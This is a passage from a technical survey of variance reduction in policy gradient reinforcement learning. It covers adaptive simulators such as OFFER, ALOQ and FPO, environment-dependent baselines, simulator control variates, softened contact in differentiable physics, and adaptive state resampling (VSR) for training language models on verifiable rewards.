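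The same growth occurs in language models, because every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer contributes a ratio comparing the current model with the version that wrote the answer. *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes remedies that accept some bias in return for less variance. One replaces the product of the ratios, w, with their geometric mean. An answer whose tokens all have a ratio of 1.05 then gets a weight of 1.05 whether it has 100 tokens or 200, although the correct weights are about 130 and 17,000. The paper's own method replaces w with w^c₁ × exp(c₂(1 − w)), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The result equals 1 when w is 1 and falls smoothly towards zero as w becomes very large, so no single answer can dominate an update. With this formula, training remained stable even when the program split each batch of answers into 64 successive updates, the last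 of which used answers from a much older version of the model.

### An event that has not happened yet

None of these remedies helps with an event that is missing from the data. OFFER's simulator step gets no signal to make the dangerous wind more common until that wind blows. If it blows on one flight in 10,000 and training starts from the true distribution, there is a 90% chance that the wind never appears in the first thousand episodes. Defensive sampling doesn't change this, since p rarely produces the wind either.

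Unless the user already knows which event to make common, the program needs some way to register which settings it has not yet tried.

### ALOQ: modelling the return

*Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control* presents ALOQ, a method that does this with a statistical model of the return. The model is a Gaussian process, which fits a smooth surface to the results so far. Given any untried combination of the policy parameters θ and the setting e, it predicts the return and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction, which is larger the further the combination lies from past trials.

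Each round has four steps:

1. Average the predicted returns of each candidate policy over p(e), and pick the policy with the highest average plus a bonus for uncertainty. This is Bayesian optimisation.
2. For that policy, pick the setting whose trial would most reduce the uncertainty about its average. This is Bayesian quadrature, quadrature being an old word for numerical integration.
3. Run the simulator with that policy and setting, and add the result to the model.
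4. Run it again with the policy that now looks best, at whichever setting is most informative about it.

ALOQ uses the true distribution when it takes the average in step 1, so it doesn't have to correct for how often it tried each setting. This means it doesn't need transition probabilities or have to multiply ratios. It also doesn't have to wait for a rare setting to come up by chance, because the model's uncertainty stays high for settings that lack trials, and step 2 can respond to that uncertainty.

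In one test, a simulated robot arm had to bring its tip close to a target by setting three joint angles. The first joint had a 5% chance of breaking in part of its range, with a large cost if it broke, and the configuration that defined the target was in that part. Over 20 runs, the median expected cost of ALOQ's final policy was 7.7. The median was 100.6 for Bayesian optimisation that treated the effect of e as noise, 94.5 for REINFORCE, and 148.0 for TRPO, a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The two policy gradient methods still performed poorly with 10,000 simulator runs.

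A version of ALOQ that kept the model but drew e from p at random had a median cost of 15.4, so the model accounts for most of the gain. Actively choosing the settings made the method more reliable, lowering the upper quartile of the cost from 102.7 to 16.7.

ALOQ works only for policies with few parameters, so it cannot handle a neural network with thousands. Its computing time per round grows with the cube of the number of simulator runs. It must also search the whole space of policies, and Paul and colleagues point out that Bayesian optimisation has rarely succeeded with more than twenty inputs. For a six-legged walking robot, they had to search an archive of gaits, each described by six numbers, instead of the controller's 36 parameters. The chosen gait worked on the physical robot when its rear legs were damaged.

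### FPO: choosing the settings that improve the policy fastest

Paul and colleagues address that limit with fingerprint policy optimisation (FPO). A policy gradient method optimises the many parameters in θ, so Bayesian optimisation only has to choose ψ. FPO looks for the ψ that gives the highest J(θ) after the next update, with J still defined by the true distribution p.

In each round, FPO runs episodes with settings from q, updates the policy and measures the new policy's expected return. It then adds the result to a Gaussian process, which predicts the next score from ψ and the current policy. To measure the return, FPO runs the new policy in every possible setting and weights the results by p, so the score reflects the true distribution. If the settings are continuous, it uses numerical integration, so the method suits problems with only a few environment variables.

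The policy update itself uses no importance weights, so its gradient is biased towards what would work under q. Sometimes this does little harm. In the helicopter example, the unweighted gradient at q = 0.5 was far too large, but it had the right sign, and TRPO limits the step size. If an ordinary flight contributed −20 instead of 1, however, the true gradient would be 10 − 19.8 = −9.8, while the unweighted one at q = 0.5 would be +490, so the update would make the policy worse. FPO would measure the lower score and learn to avoid that ψ for similar policies, thereby balancing bias against variance without calculating either.

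The Gaussian process recognises similar policies from a short description of each one, which Paul and colleagues call a fingerprint. They fit a bell-shaped distribution to either the states the policy visits or the actions it takes, and add the number of updates so far. The fingerprint's length depends on the number of state or action variables, not on the size of the neural network. A crude summary is enough because the process only has to identify which ψ worked for similar policies. The number of updates alone did not work, because the Gaussian process then treated all differences in score as noise.

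### Three tests of FPO

Paul and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks, each with 10 random starts, using TRPO to update the policy. The table gives the median expected return of the final policy under the true distribution. EPOpt trains only on the episodes at one end of the range of scores.

| Method | Cliff walker | Half cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPO, state fingerprint | 441.5 | 5,464.0 | 674.2 |
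| FPO, action fingerprint | 432.6 | 5,231.8 | 519.4 |
| Random ψ at each update | 358.9 | 2,132.6 | 575.6 |
| Every setting, weighted by p | not run | 2,796.0 | 273.4 |
| EPOpt | 282.1 | 4,066.0 | −1,606.6 |
| OFFER | not run | 1,097.4 | not run |
| Ordinary sampling | −135.5 | 1,071.1 | −1,669.4 |

In cliff walker, an agent moves along a line and earns more the further it goes, but loses 5,000 if it falls off a cliff whose position varies between episodes. The cliff is rarely close, and FPO learned to simulate close cliffs more often. ALOQ's median was only 57.2, because even this task's small network has 47 parameters. Paul and colleagues did not run OFFER here because, they say, the derivative of q with respect to ψ has no analytical solution. That obstacle seems minor if q was a beta distribution, as p was, since standard numerical software can compute the derivative.

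The half cheetah is a simulated two-legged runner. In 98% of episodes its target speed is 2, and in the other 2% the target is 4 and carries a large bonus. OFFER and ordinary sampling both settled on a policy that ignored the higher target. FPO raised the probability of that target first to 0.5 and then to about 0.6, and its policy earned about five times as much as OFFER's. EPOpt came closer to FPO but needed about five times as many samples.

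For the ant, a four-legged robot, any speed above 2 carries a 5% chance of damage, which brings a large penalty and ends the episode. With ordinary sampling, the policy improved for about 750 updates, but its expected return dropped sharply once the ant became fast enough to risk damage. Paul and colleagues could not run OFFER because computing its weights requires the transition model. FPO settled on a simulated damage rate of about 0.5. To test whether adjusting the rate was worthwhile, they also trained with it fixed at 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7. All five versions learned more slowly at first but eventually matched FPO.

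On the ant, learning ψ saved training time but didn't produce a better final policy. An engineer who guessed a fixed rate anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 would have ended up with one just as good. On half cheetah, FPO clearly beat a ψ chosen at random, but the paper reports no fixed rates for that task, so it's unclear whether a constant 0.6 would have done as well.

### Low variance or fast improvement?

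Ciosek and Whiteson minimise the variance of the gradient because it is a known cause of slow learning. A standard result, which Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, set out before criticising it, makes the connection exact. For a plain gradient step of size α with an unbiased estimate g,

expected improvement ≥ (α − Lα²/2) × |∇J|² − (Lα²/2) × Var[g]

where L limits how quickly the gradient can change as θ moves. If L = 1, α = 0.1 and the true gradient has length 1, the right-hand side is 0.095 − 0.005 × Var[g]. The step is guaranteed to help on average only if the variance is below 19. For a fixed step size, the proposal with the least variance therefore gives the largest guaranteed improvement, and the two goals recommend the same ψ. They can come apart when the estimate is biased, when the actual improvement is well above the guaranteed minimum, or when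 the update is not a plain gradient step.

When the goal is to reduce gradient variance, every episode supplies an estimate of how to change ψ, so the program doesn't have to score each new policy separately. OFFER's convergence proof for θ holds even if ψ is badly chosen, but it doesn't cover FPO's biased gradients.

Researchers still pursue low variance, mostly by changing how the agent picks actions during training. The physics is then the same under the sampling and target distributions, so the transition probabilities cancel out of the correction. Papini and colleagues alternate between fitting a low-variance sampling policy and improving the target policy, and report faster learning. The method in *Actor-Critic with Active Importance Sampling* (Molaei, Paczolay and colleagues, 2026) beats a simple actor-critic method on an inverted pendulum and on the half cheetah, without the added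 rare event. *On the Relation between Policy Improvement and Off-Policy Minimum-Variance Policy Evaluation* (Metelli, Meta and Restelli, 2023) shows that minimising variance can itself improve the policy in some circumstances. None of these methods can make a storm more frequent, because the sampling policy controls only the agent's actions.

The strongest evidence for Paul and colleagues' objection to the variance goal is the table row where the program ran every setting and weighted the results by p. This eliminates the bias and noise that come from drawing settings at random, yet the method scored about half as much as FPO on half cheetah and did worse than a random ψ on the ant.

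The half cheetah's reward may explain why a correct gradient could hurt training. The reward falls in proportion to the distance from the target speed. Suppose it falls equally fast for both targets, and the cheetah gets the bonus only near speed 4. Between 2 and 4, running one unit faster then lowers the reward by 1 in 98% of episodes and raises it by 1 in the other 2%, so the average change is −0.96. An accurate gradient therefore pushes the cheetah back to 2, which is a local optimum, and OFFER's theorem guarantees no more than that. When the higher target appears in 60% of episodes, the unweighted average change is +0.2, and training pushes the cheetah towards the bonus.

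If this explanation is right, it also complicates the case for FPO. The true score falls while the cheetah is between the two speeds, so choosing the best score after one update would not move it from one speed to the other. FPO's bonus for uncertain settings may have done that instead. Paul and colleagues' comparison therefore favours FPO as a whole over OFFER on this task but doesn't isolate the effect of the improvement goal.

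Theory also gives a reason to doubt variance as the sole measure. Chung and colleagues studied a task with one decision among three actions, worth 1, 0.7 and 0. They varied the baseline, a number subtracted from the reward, which changes the variance of the gradient but not its average. They used the natural policy gradient, a method related to TRPO that rescales each step according to its effect on the action probabilities. The baseline that minimizes variance can be below 0.7. Choosing the second-best action then makes that action more likely, so with some probability the agent keeps choosing it and never switches to the best one. A different baseline with more variance leads to the best action with probability 1. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) also finds that the usual baseline helps the natural policy gradient by making its updates less aggressive, while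 the variance remains unbounded with or without it.

These results show that when two gradient estimates have the same average, the less noisy one can lead to a worse final policy. They concern baselines, not simulator settings, so they don't show that OFFER's goal is wrong.

Minimising variance suits a simulator that draws its settings once per episode, provided the current policy already gets large gradients from the rare event. FPO suits cases where the weights are unavailable or unstable and the settings are few enough to score each new policy under p. Because FPO scores only the next update, it can miss settings that lower the score now but lead to a better policy later. Paul and colleagues left scoring over several updates for future work.

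## Can the noise be cut without changing which situations are sampled?

An adaptive simulator is worth using only if it works better than simpler ways of reducing gradient variance. An engineer can leave the distribution of the environment variables alone and subtract the part of each return that is due to the weather, use an imperfect simulator to cancel noise in real data, or soften the simulated physics so that its gradients are less erratic.

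### A separate baseline for each kind of weather

Most policy gradient methods subtract a baseline from the return and multiply the difference by ∇ log π(a | s). The baseline is usually the average return from the current state. In dangerous wind, even a good action leads to a return far below that average, so the update makes the action less likely. The update can also make a poor action more likely if the weather was calm. These errors cancel over many episodes, but they make individual updates noisy.

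A baseline b(s, e) that depends on the environment variable as well as the state removes much of this noise. Subtracting it changes the average estimate, for a given s and e, by

Σ π(a | s) × ∇ log π(a | s) × b(s, e) = b(s, e) × Σ ∇π(a | s) = b(s, e) × ∇1 = 0

where the sums run over the actions. The last steps work because the action probabilities always add up to 1, and the derivative of a constant is zero. The baseline can move outside the sum only if the agent's action does not affect e. If the helicopter could fly into a sheltered valley, the wind it met would depend on its choice, and subtracting the average return for that wind would remove some of the credit for choosing the valley.

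Suppose the helicopter's policy picks one of two actions with equal probability, and ∇ log π is +1 for the better action and −1 for the worse one. The better action returns 101 in ordinary wind and −9,000 in dangerous wind, and the worse one returns 99 and −11,000. The average contribution to the gradient is then 1 in ordinary wind and 1,000 in dangerous wind, as in the first section. The average return over all weather is −1. With that as the baseline, an ordinary episode contributes 102 or −100, and a dangerous one contributes −8,999 or 10,999. With a baseline of 100 for ordinary wind and −10,000 for dangerous wind, every ordinary episode contributes 1 and every dangerous one contributes 1,000. The table shows the variance of one sample.

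| Simulated rate of dangerous wind | Baseline of −1 in all weather | Separate baselines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, as in the world | about 1,020,000 | about 9,880 |
| The best q for that baseline | about 40,000 (q ≈ 0.5) | 0 (q ≈ 0.91) |

Separate baselines cut the variance about a hundredfold without any change to the simulator. The remaining variance of 9,880 is the first section's figure for ordinary sampling. No baseline can reduce it, because it comes from the difference between the two kinds of weather and from the rarity of dangerous wind, which is still absent from many batches.

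Baselines therefore reduce the variation among episodes with the same setting, while the proposal q mainly addresses the variation between settings. A fair test of an adaptive simulator would give the fixed-sampling method the same kind of baseline, so that the comparison measures only what adaptive sampling adds.

### Learning a baseline for a whole sequence of gusts

*Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) proves the same result for conditions that change throughout an episode. At each step, the baseline can depend on the whole future sequence of gusts, even though the agent cannot see that sequence when it acts. The training program needs only a record of the sequence afterwards. Unlike OFFER, this method doesn't require knowing p or controlling the wind.

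In one of their tests, an agent assigned incoming jobs to two servers. The best policy is to choose the shorter queue, but a standard actor-critic method struggled to learn it because a burst of large jobs produced a poor return whatever the agent did. A baseline that accounted for job arrivals cut the gradient variance by a factor of 50 and raised the test reward by 33%.

Such a baseline is hard to learn because it depends on a long sequence. Mao and colleagues first tried a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, but it brought no significant improvement. Two other methods worked, both of which replay the same sequence several times. One trains a separate value network for each of ten fixed sequences. The other adapts a shared network to each new sequence, using half of the episodes to set the baseline for the other half and vice versa, so that no episode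 influences its own baseline. The shared network did best in the end.

They also tested a walker in random wind, a half cheetah on floating tiles and a robot arm following a moving target. On 100 unseen sequences, the new baselines improved the reward by between 25% and a factor of three. In another experiment, an adversary learned to produce disturbances that made the task harder. When those disturbances were highly variable, training failed with the ordinary baseline but improved the policy with the new one. This is direct evidence that such baselines remain useful when the simulator adapts.

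*Variance Reduced Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning With Policy Gradient* (2024) applies the idea to domain randomisation, which trains a policy under many randomly drawn simulator settings so that it can cope with all of them. The method divides the range of settings into regions and learns a baseline for each region. This takes less computation than learning a baseline for every setting, but leaves some variance within each region. Its tests covered six robot control tasks.

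### Using a biased simulator to cancel noise

A baseline is a special case of a control variate, a quantity with a known average that rises and falls with the one of interest. Let X be an estimate from the real environment and Y the corresponding estimate from a simulator. The corrected estimate is

Z = X − λ × (Y − E[Y])

The estimate X − λ(Y − E[Y]) has the same average as X for any fixed λ. If a real flight starts from an easy position, a simulated flight from the same position also scores above average, and subtracting λ times that surplus removes some of the luck from X. The best λ is Cov(X, Y)/Var(Y), which reduces the variance to (1 − ρ²) × Var(X), where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, while 0.5 leaves 75%. A simulator that overstates every return by 50 works as well as an accurate one, because the error appears in both Y and E[Y]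 and cancels.

Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, use this to train the value function of an actor-critic method. For each real step, the program resets the simulator to the same state, repeats the action and records the simulated next state. It computes an error δ for both versions, which is the value function's estimate minus the sum of the reward and the discounted value of the next state. It then minimises

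E_real[ δ_real² − λ × δ_sim² ] + λ × E_sim[ w × δ_sim² ]

Here w is how often a state and action occur together in the real data, divided by how often they do in the simulated data. The two λ terms cancel on average. An importance weight is still necessary, but it covers a single state and action rather than multiplying ratios over a whole episode.

Hemo and colleagues proved that the expected gradient is the same for every λ. With n real steps and unlimited simulated data, its variance is

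(1/n) × ( Var[b_real − λ × b_sim] + σ² )

where b_real and b_sim are the average gradients for a given state and action, and σ² is the noise from the random choice of the real next state. The simulator draws its next state independently, so it cannot reduce σ². It can only reduce the noise that comes from which states and actions happened to enter the real data. A gust that strikes the helicopter without warning belongs to σ², so this method leaves in place the very noise that OFFER was built to remove.

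In the experiments, the "real" environment was a second simulation with different physics. For a humanoid robot under altered gravity, the control variate gave better value estimates than real data alone at every sample size. Simply mixing real and simulated data did best with the fewest real samples but fell behind after about 2,000.

How much the control variate improved policies depended on the gap between the simulator and reality. On the ant, the methods performed similarly when the gap was small or medium, and the control variate did clearly better when it was large. But its λ, which the program adjusts automatically, averaged 0.37 for the small gap and only 0.08 for the large one, so it was hardly using the simulator as a control variate where its lead was largest. The published settings also gave it five value-function updates per real step, while training on real data alone got one.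 In a separate test with one policy update per real step, it roughly matched training on real data alone when the gap was large, while simple mixing did worse. Its clearest advantage over mixing is that a bad simulator harms it little.

The proof assumes w is known exactly. In practice a classifier estimates w, and the program caps the estimate at 3 and keeps the total loss from going negative, so the gradient may be slightly biased. The method also requires the full real state to reset the simulator, which rules out tasks where part of the state, such as the wind, is hidden. Hemo and colleagues apply the correction to the value function and leave the policy gradient for future work. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (2025) uses control variates for the policy gradient.

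### Why hard contact makes gradients erratic

REINFORCE needs only the rewards from a simulator. A differentiable simulator also computes how a small change in each action would change the return, and the training program can use these derivatives to find the gradient for θ. In smooth problems, this "first-order" gradient is often much less noisy than REINFORCE's estimate.

Contact can reverse the advantage. When a robot's foot meets hard ground, the force rises steeply over a tiny distance, so the derivative is very large. The program multiplies the derivatives from successive steps, and the product can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022), Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one block pushing another, with a spring modeling the contact. The first-order gradient worked better than a REINFORCE-style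 one at a spring stiffness of 10, but worse at 1,000.

Measured variance can be low even when the gradient estimate is wrong. A batch that misses the rare, very large derivatives shows little scatter, but its average is wrong, as with a batch of flights that includes no dangerous wind. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias and found it in models of friction. As the friction model becomes more realistic, the derivative is non-zero over a narrower range of speeds, and the variance grows in inverse proportion to the width of that range. If the width shrinks to zero, every sampled derivative is zero, so the estimate has no variance but is still wrong.

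Their method leaves the physics unchanged. It averages the first-order and REINFORCE-style gradients, with weights chosen to keep variance low, but limits the first-order gradient's weight when the two disagree. In a simulated tennis task, a policy trained with the first-order gradient alone missed many balls. A policy trained with the combined gradient learned to return them, slightly faster than one trained with the REINFORCE-style gradient alone.

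### Softening the contact

The alternative is to change the physics. In an exact model of hard contact, the ground pushes on a foot only when the gap between them is zero, so force × gap = 0. A softened model replaces this with

force × gap = μ

where μ is a small positive number. With μ = 0.01, a foot at a distance of 0.1 from the ground already receives a force of 0.1, in the simulator's units. *Dexterous Contact-Rich Manipulation via the Contact Trust Region* (2025) describes the result as a force field between bodies that are not touching. A larger μ spreads the rise in force over a greater distance and so makes the derivatives smaller, but they are then derivatives for a world in which the ground pushes on feet that have not reached it.

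The contact model can change what a robot learns. In *Learning Deployable Locomotion Control via Differentiable Simulation* (2024), a four-legged robot trained with first-order gradients and soft contact learned to hop. With hard contact, it placed its feet badly and sometimes failed. A smoothed hard-contact model produced a stable gait, so some forms of softening harm the learned gait much less than others.

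Zhang, Jin and Wang (2023), in *Adaptive Barrier Smoothing for First-Order Policy Gradient with Contact Dynamics*, soften the contact only where it causes trouble. They proved that the large derivatives come mainly from points that are close to an obstacle but not yet touching it. Their program therefore resets μ at every simulated step, according to the distance d from the nearest such point to an obstacle:

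μ = 0.01 × (100d² + 1)⁻⁴

This gives 0.01 at the moment of contact, about 0.0006 at a distance of 0.1, and about 10⁻¹⁰ at a distance of 1. On the half cheetah, a constant μ of 10⁻¹⁰ kept the bias small but slowed learning, while a constant μ of 0.01 led to more bias and a lower final return. The adaptive rule gave a better balance than either. On a ball-throwing task, it also beat a constant μ, unsoftened first-order gradients and a REINFORCE-style method.

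These experiments are better evidence than the accompanying bound on the bias. Zhang and colleagues derive the bound for systems with a single, frictionless contact point. It is never smaller than the largest contribution that the exact contact force can make to the gradient, so a method that left out the contact force could satisfy it.

Both μ and OFFER's ψ are simulator parameters that engineers adjust to reduce gradient variance. But OFFER changes only how often each setting e occurs, and the weight p/q corrects for that change. Softening contact changes R(e, θ), the return within each setting, and no importance weight can correct for that when the physics is deterministic. FPO also accepts biased gradients, but it measures each new policy's return under p and uses the result to adjust ψ. Zhang and colleagues' rule depends only on distance, so it does not reduce μ in response to a policy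 scoring badly with hard contact.

The bias shrinks only as the softening is reduced. Suh and colleagues suggest starting with soft contact and making it more realistic as training goes on. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) limits smoothing to stiff contacts, where it averages the derivative over small random changes in the robot's configuration. *DiffContact* (2026) uses a relaxed gradient that points towards possible changes of contact, such as lifting or sliding a foot, and approaches the exact derivative as the relaxation vanishes. This method improved a four-legged robot's policies. Until the softening is negligible, only a test with hard contact can show whether a policy relies on forces that do not exist.

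## How is the idea used in training language models?

A language model learning mathematics can spend most of its training on problems that teach it nothing, because they are so hard that every attempt fails or so easy that every attempt succeeds. Researchers have therefore begun to adapt which problems the model practises on, how many times it tries each one, and how far into a solution it starts.

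### When every attempt gets the same mark

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The policy is the language model, and its actions are the tokens it writes. A prompt is the text that sets the problem. The pass rate, c, is the chance that the current policy answers a given prompt correctly. The usual goal is to maximise the average of c over the training prompts.

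Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method that trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, has the model answer each prompt several times. It then compares the reward rᵢ of each answer with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

The update raises the probability of answers with a positive Aᵢ and lowers the probability of the others. If one of eight answers is right, its Aᵢ is +2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. The group mean is a baseline for that prompt, much like the separate baselines for each kind of weather.

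If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every Aᵢ is zero and the group contributes no gradient. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, point out that this often happens by chance on prompts the model can sometimes solve. At a pass rate of 0.1, eight attempts all fail 43% of the time. (The paper gives 19%, which is the figure for sixteen attempts.) One small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, succeeded on 26.5% of single attempts but solved 81.3% of the same prompts at least once in 256 attempts.

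### Which states give the least noisy gradient

*Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) applies the variance question to single states instead of whole prompts. A state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. A model can have almost no chance of solving a problem from the beginning, while its success from halfway through a good solution is uncertain. The useful states may therefore lie partway through answers to problems the model rarely solves.

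Let d(s) be how often the current policy visits state s. It takes the place of the true distribution p, and the program may draw states from a proposal q instead. With a baseline b(s), one weighted sample of the gradient is

[d(s) / q(s)] × (r − b(s)) × ∇ log π(a | s)

where a is the next token and r is the final reward. Let M(s) be the average of (r − b(s))² × |∇ log π(a | s)|² in state s. The variance, summed over all the policy's parameters, is then

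Σ d(s)² M(s) / q(s) − |∇J|²

This has the same form as the variance in the helicopter example, so the general best-proposal rule gives q(s) ∝ d(s) × √M(s).

Two conditions simplify M(s). The first is that, within a state, the average of |∇ log π|² is the same for attempts that succeed and attempts that fail. Call this average G(s). The best baseline is then the state's own pass rate c(s), and

M(s) = G(s) × average of (r − c(s))² = G(s) × σ(s)²

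where σ(s) is the standard deviation of success. For a pass/fail reward, σ = √(c(1 − c)). The second condition is that G(s) is the same in every state, so that it drops out of the proportion. What remains is

q(s) ∝ d(s) × σ(s)

The program should sample each state in proportion to how often the policy visits it multiplied by how uncertain the outcome is from there. If the policy visits three states equally often, with pass rates of 0, 0.02 and 0.5, the program should sample the third most often and the first not at all.

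| Pass rate c | σ | Share of visits | Best share | Best share with 10% ordinary sampling mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33.3% | 0% | 3.3% |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 33.3% | 21.9% | 23.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33.3% | 78.1% | 73.6% |

Sampling with the best shares roughly halves the part of the variance that depends on q. About two-thirds of that reduction comes from dropping the state with a pass rate of 0 and dividing the samples equally between the other two. The remaining third comes from weighting by σ.

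Neither condition holds exactly in a real model. For example, a policy might have a single parameter that sets its chance c of giving the right answer. Its ∇ log π is then 1 − c for a right answer and −c for a wrong one. At c = 0.02, the squared lengths of these gradients are 0.96 and 0.0004, so the first condition fails badly. The general rule then gives q ∝ d × σ², and the state with a pass rate of 0.02 should get 7% of the samples instead of 22%. A real answer contains many tokens, so the size of its gradient probably depends much less on whether the result is right.

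Wang and colleagues also proved that d × σ still beats ordinary sampling if the relative variation of the gradient scale, M/σ², from state to state is less than two-thirds of the standard deviation of σ. With a pass/fail reward, σ lies between 0 and 0.5, so its standard deviation is at most 0.25, and the scale can vary by no more than about 17%. The rule may well reduce variance outside this narrow range, but only measurement would show that.

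### The task that always fails

A state with a pass rate of exactly 0 contributes nothing to the current gradient, so leaving it out causes no immediate error. But practice on related problems might raise the pass rate to 0.02, and a program that never samples the state cannot detect the increase. Similarly, OFFER cannot learn from a dangerous wind that has not yet occurred.

Estimating σ from a few attempts makes this worse. If the model's pass rate on a problem is 0.02, there is an 85% chance that all eight attempts fail, which gives a measured σ of 0. A program that relied on such measurements would discard many problems that the model can sometimes solve.

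The remedy is the defensive sampling described earlier, which mixes in some ordinary sampling:

q(s) = (1 − ε) × best share + ε × d(s)

The last column of the table uses ε = 0.1. Every state that the policy visits then stays in play.

The proposal also gives less weight to states that the policy has mastered, since σ is 0.14 at a pass rate of 0.98, just as it is at 0.02. Wang and colleagues show the effect in a 7 × 7 maze, which is small enough to compute d and σ exactly. The best proposal concentrates near the goal early in training, then moves back towards the start as the policy masters the squares closer to the goal. People who train robots sometimes design such a "reverse curriculum" by hand, but here it follows from the formula.

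### How VSR approximates the rule

Computing d and σ for a language model would take far too many attempts. The practical method, variance-driven state resampling (VSR), replaces both with cheap estimates:

1. Start some groups of attempts from fresh prompts and the others from stored partial solutions. The stored share was 50% in the mathematics experiments and 30% in the agent tasks.
2. Have the model write eight continuations from each starting point, and apply the usual GRPO-style update to the new tokens only.
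3. Whenever an attempt from a fresh prompt succeeds, store its partial solutions with an estimate of σ for each.
4. Draw stored partial solutions in proportion to that estimate, and delete them when they get old. In the agent tasks this happened after five updates.

The estimate needs no extra attempts. If the model solved the original prompt at a rate of c₀, and a partial solution covers a fraction α of a successful answer, the estimated pass rate from there is

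ĉ = (1 − α) × c₀ + α

and the estimated σ is √(ĉ(1 − ĉ)). When one attempt in eight succeeded, σ is 0.33 at the start of the successful answer, 0.50 halfway through and 0.28 at the 90% mark, so VSR mostly restarts the model near the middle.

Wang and colleagues first checked this formula by cutting successful DeepSeek-R1 solutions at different points and having Qwen2.5-7B finish them. Qwen's average success rate rose almost linearly with the fraction of the solution supplied. They also measured σ directly for 150 partial solutions, using 16 continuations of each. The measured values had a correlation of 0.44 with the formula's estimates, which is enough for a rough ranking but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

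The exact method would multiply each sample by d/q, which is proportional to 1/σ. GRPO seems to apply this correction already, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If the program drew states in proportion to d × σ, the two factors of σ would cancel and the update would follow the true gradient. But ordinary GRPO divides by σ without changing the sampling, so in large groups it gives a prompt with a pass rate of 0.02 about 3.6 times the weight of one with a pass rate of 0.5.

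VSR doesn't achieve this cancellation. It never estimates d/q, its σ is crude, and it stores only partial solutions from successful attempts. It also trains on every token after the restart, whereas the theorem concerns a single token at the sampled state, so the later parts of solutions get extra training. Wang and colleagues say that VSR applies no density correction and does not optimise any one fixed reweighted objective, and they call it a "biased adaptive reset-state procedure". Their separate convergence theorem covers an idealised algorithm with exact weights and a different update rule.

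There is a practical reason to keep only successful attempts. At the latest cut tested, 62% of the groups that continued a failed attempt failed entirely, compared with 4% of those that continued a successful one. But 36% of the groups from failed attempts had mixed results, so the filter also discards useful states, including those from which the model might learn to recover from a mistake.

### What VSR gained

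For the mathematics experiments, Wang and colleagues picked 1,000 problems that Qwen2.5-7B had solved at most once in 32 attempts. Because successes were so rare, they initially filled VSR's store with partial solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The table shows average percentage accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 37.2 |
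| Imitation of the expert solutions | 6.9 | not reported |
| GRPO | 15.4 | 36.1 |
| GRPO with uniform restarts from expert solutions | 17.1 | not reported |
| GRPO with VSR | 19.1 | 37.6 |

For Qwen, VSR scored 1.5 points higher than GRPO but only 0.4 higher than the untrained model, so most of the gap came from GRPO making the model worse. Wang and colleagues attribute this decline to GRPO repeatedly drawing nearly all its gradient from the few prompts that occasionally gave mixed results.

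For Llama, VSR beat GRPO by 3.7 points. Uniform restarts from expert solutions account for 1.7 of those points, and the other 2.0 come from VSR's additions, which include the model's own recent solutions and the weighting by σ. Most of the 2.0 points come from one benchmark, MATH500, where VSR scored 54.0 and uniform restarts scored 43.7. On the other five benchmarks, VSR averaged 12.1 and uniform restarts averaged 11.7. Each figure comes from a single training run.

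The comparison is cleaner on the agent tasks, because the model restarted only from its own successes. In BabyAI, an agent follows written instructions in a grid of rooms. Wang and colleagues added VSR to GiGPO, a relative of GRPO for multi-step tasks, and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B. The success rate rose from 30.4% with GiGPO alone to 47.6% with VSR. It still reached 46.1% when they drew the stored states uniformly, but only 36.7% when they kept the weighting and stopped updating the store.

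In these runs, the variance weighting accounts for 1.5 of the 17.2 points gained, or about 9%. Wang and colleagues then ran the weighted and uniform versions three times each. The weighted version averaged 48.2% and the uniform one 44.0%. With the single GiGPO run as the baseline, the weighting would account for 4.2 of the 17.8 points gained, or about 24%.

Even that larger share is uncertain. The three uniform runs scored 46.1, 39.1 and 46.9, and the three weighted runs scored 47.6, 50.8 and 46.1. The difference between the averages is only about 1.5 times its standard error, and most of it comes from one poor uniform run. Restarting from recent successes probably provides most of the gain in BabyAI, and weighting by σ may add a little.

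VSR also helped in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, where it raised the same model's success rate from 12.7% to 18.8%. A larger model, Qwen2.5-3B, improved less in BabyAI, from 42.9% to 49.1%. Restarts also reduced computation. Over 150 updates, the smaller model generated 39 million tokens with VSR and 81 million without it, partly because the program supplied the beginnings of many attempts.

### Prompts, attempts and tasks

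A training program can adapt more than restart states. Xiong and colleagues vary the number of answers the model writes for each prompt, as does *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (GVM; Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025). *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training* (PCL; Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) chooses which prompts to use. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has a second language model rewrite the tasks.

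| Method | What it adapts | What the policy update aims for | Correction for the adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSR | Starting states | Success, through a GRPO-style update | None |
| Reinforce-Ada | Number of answers per prompt | High average log pass rate | None back to the average pass rate |
| GVM | Number of answers per prompt | High average log pass rate, or GRPO's own goal | Divides by the number of answers |
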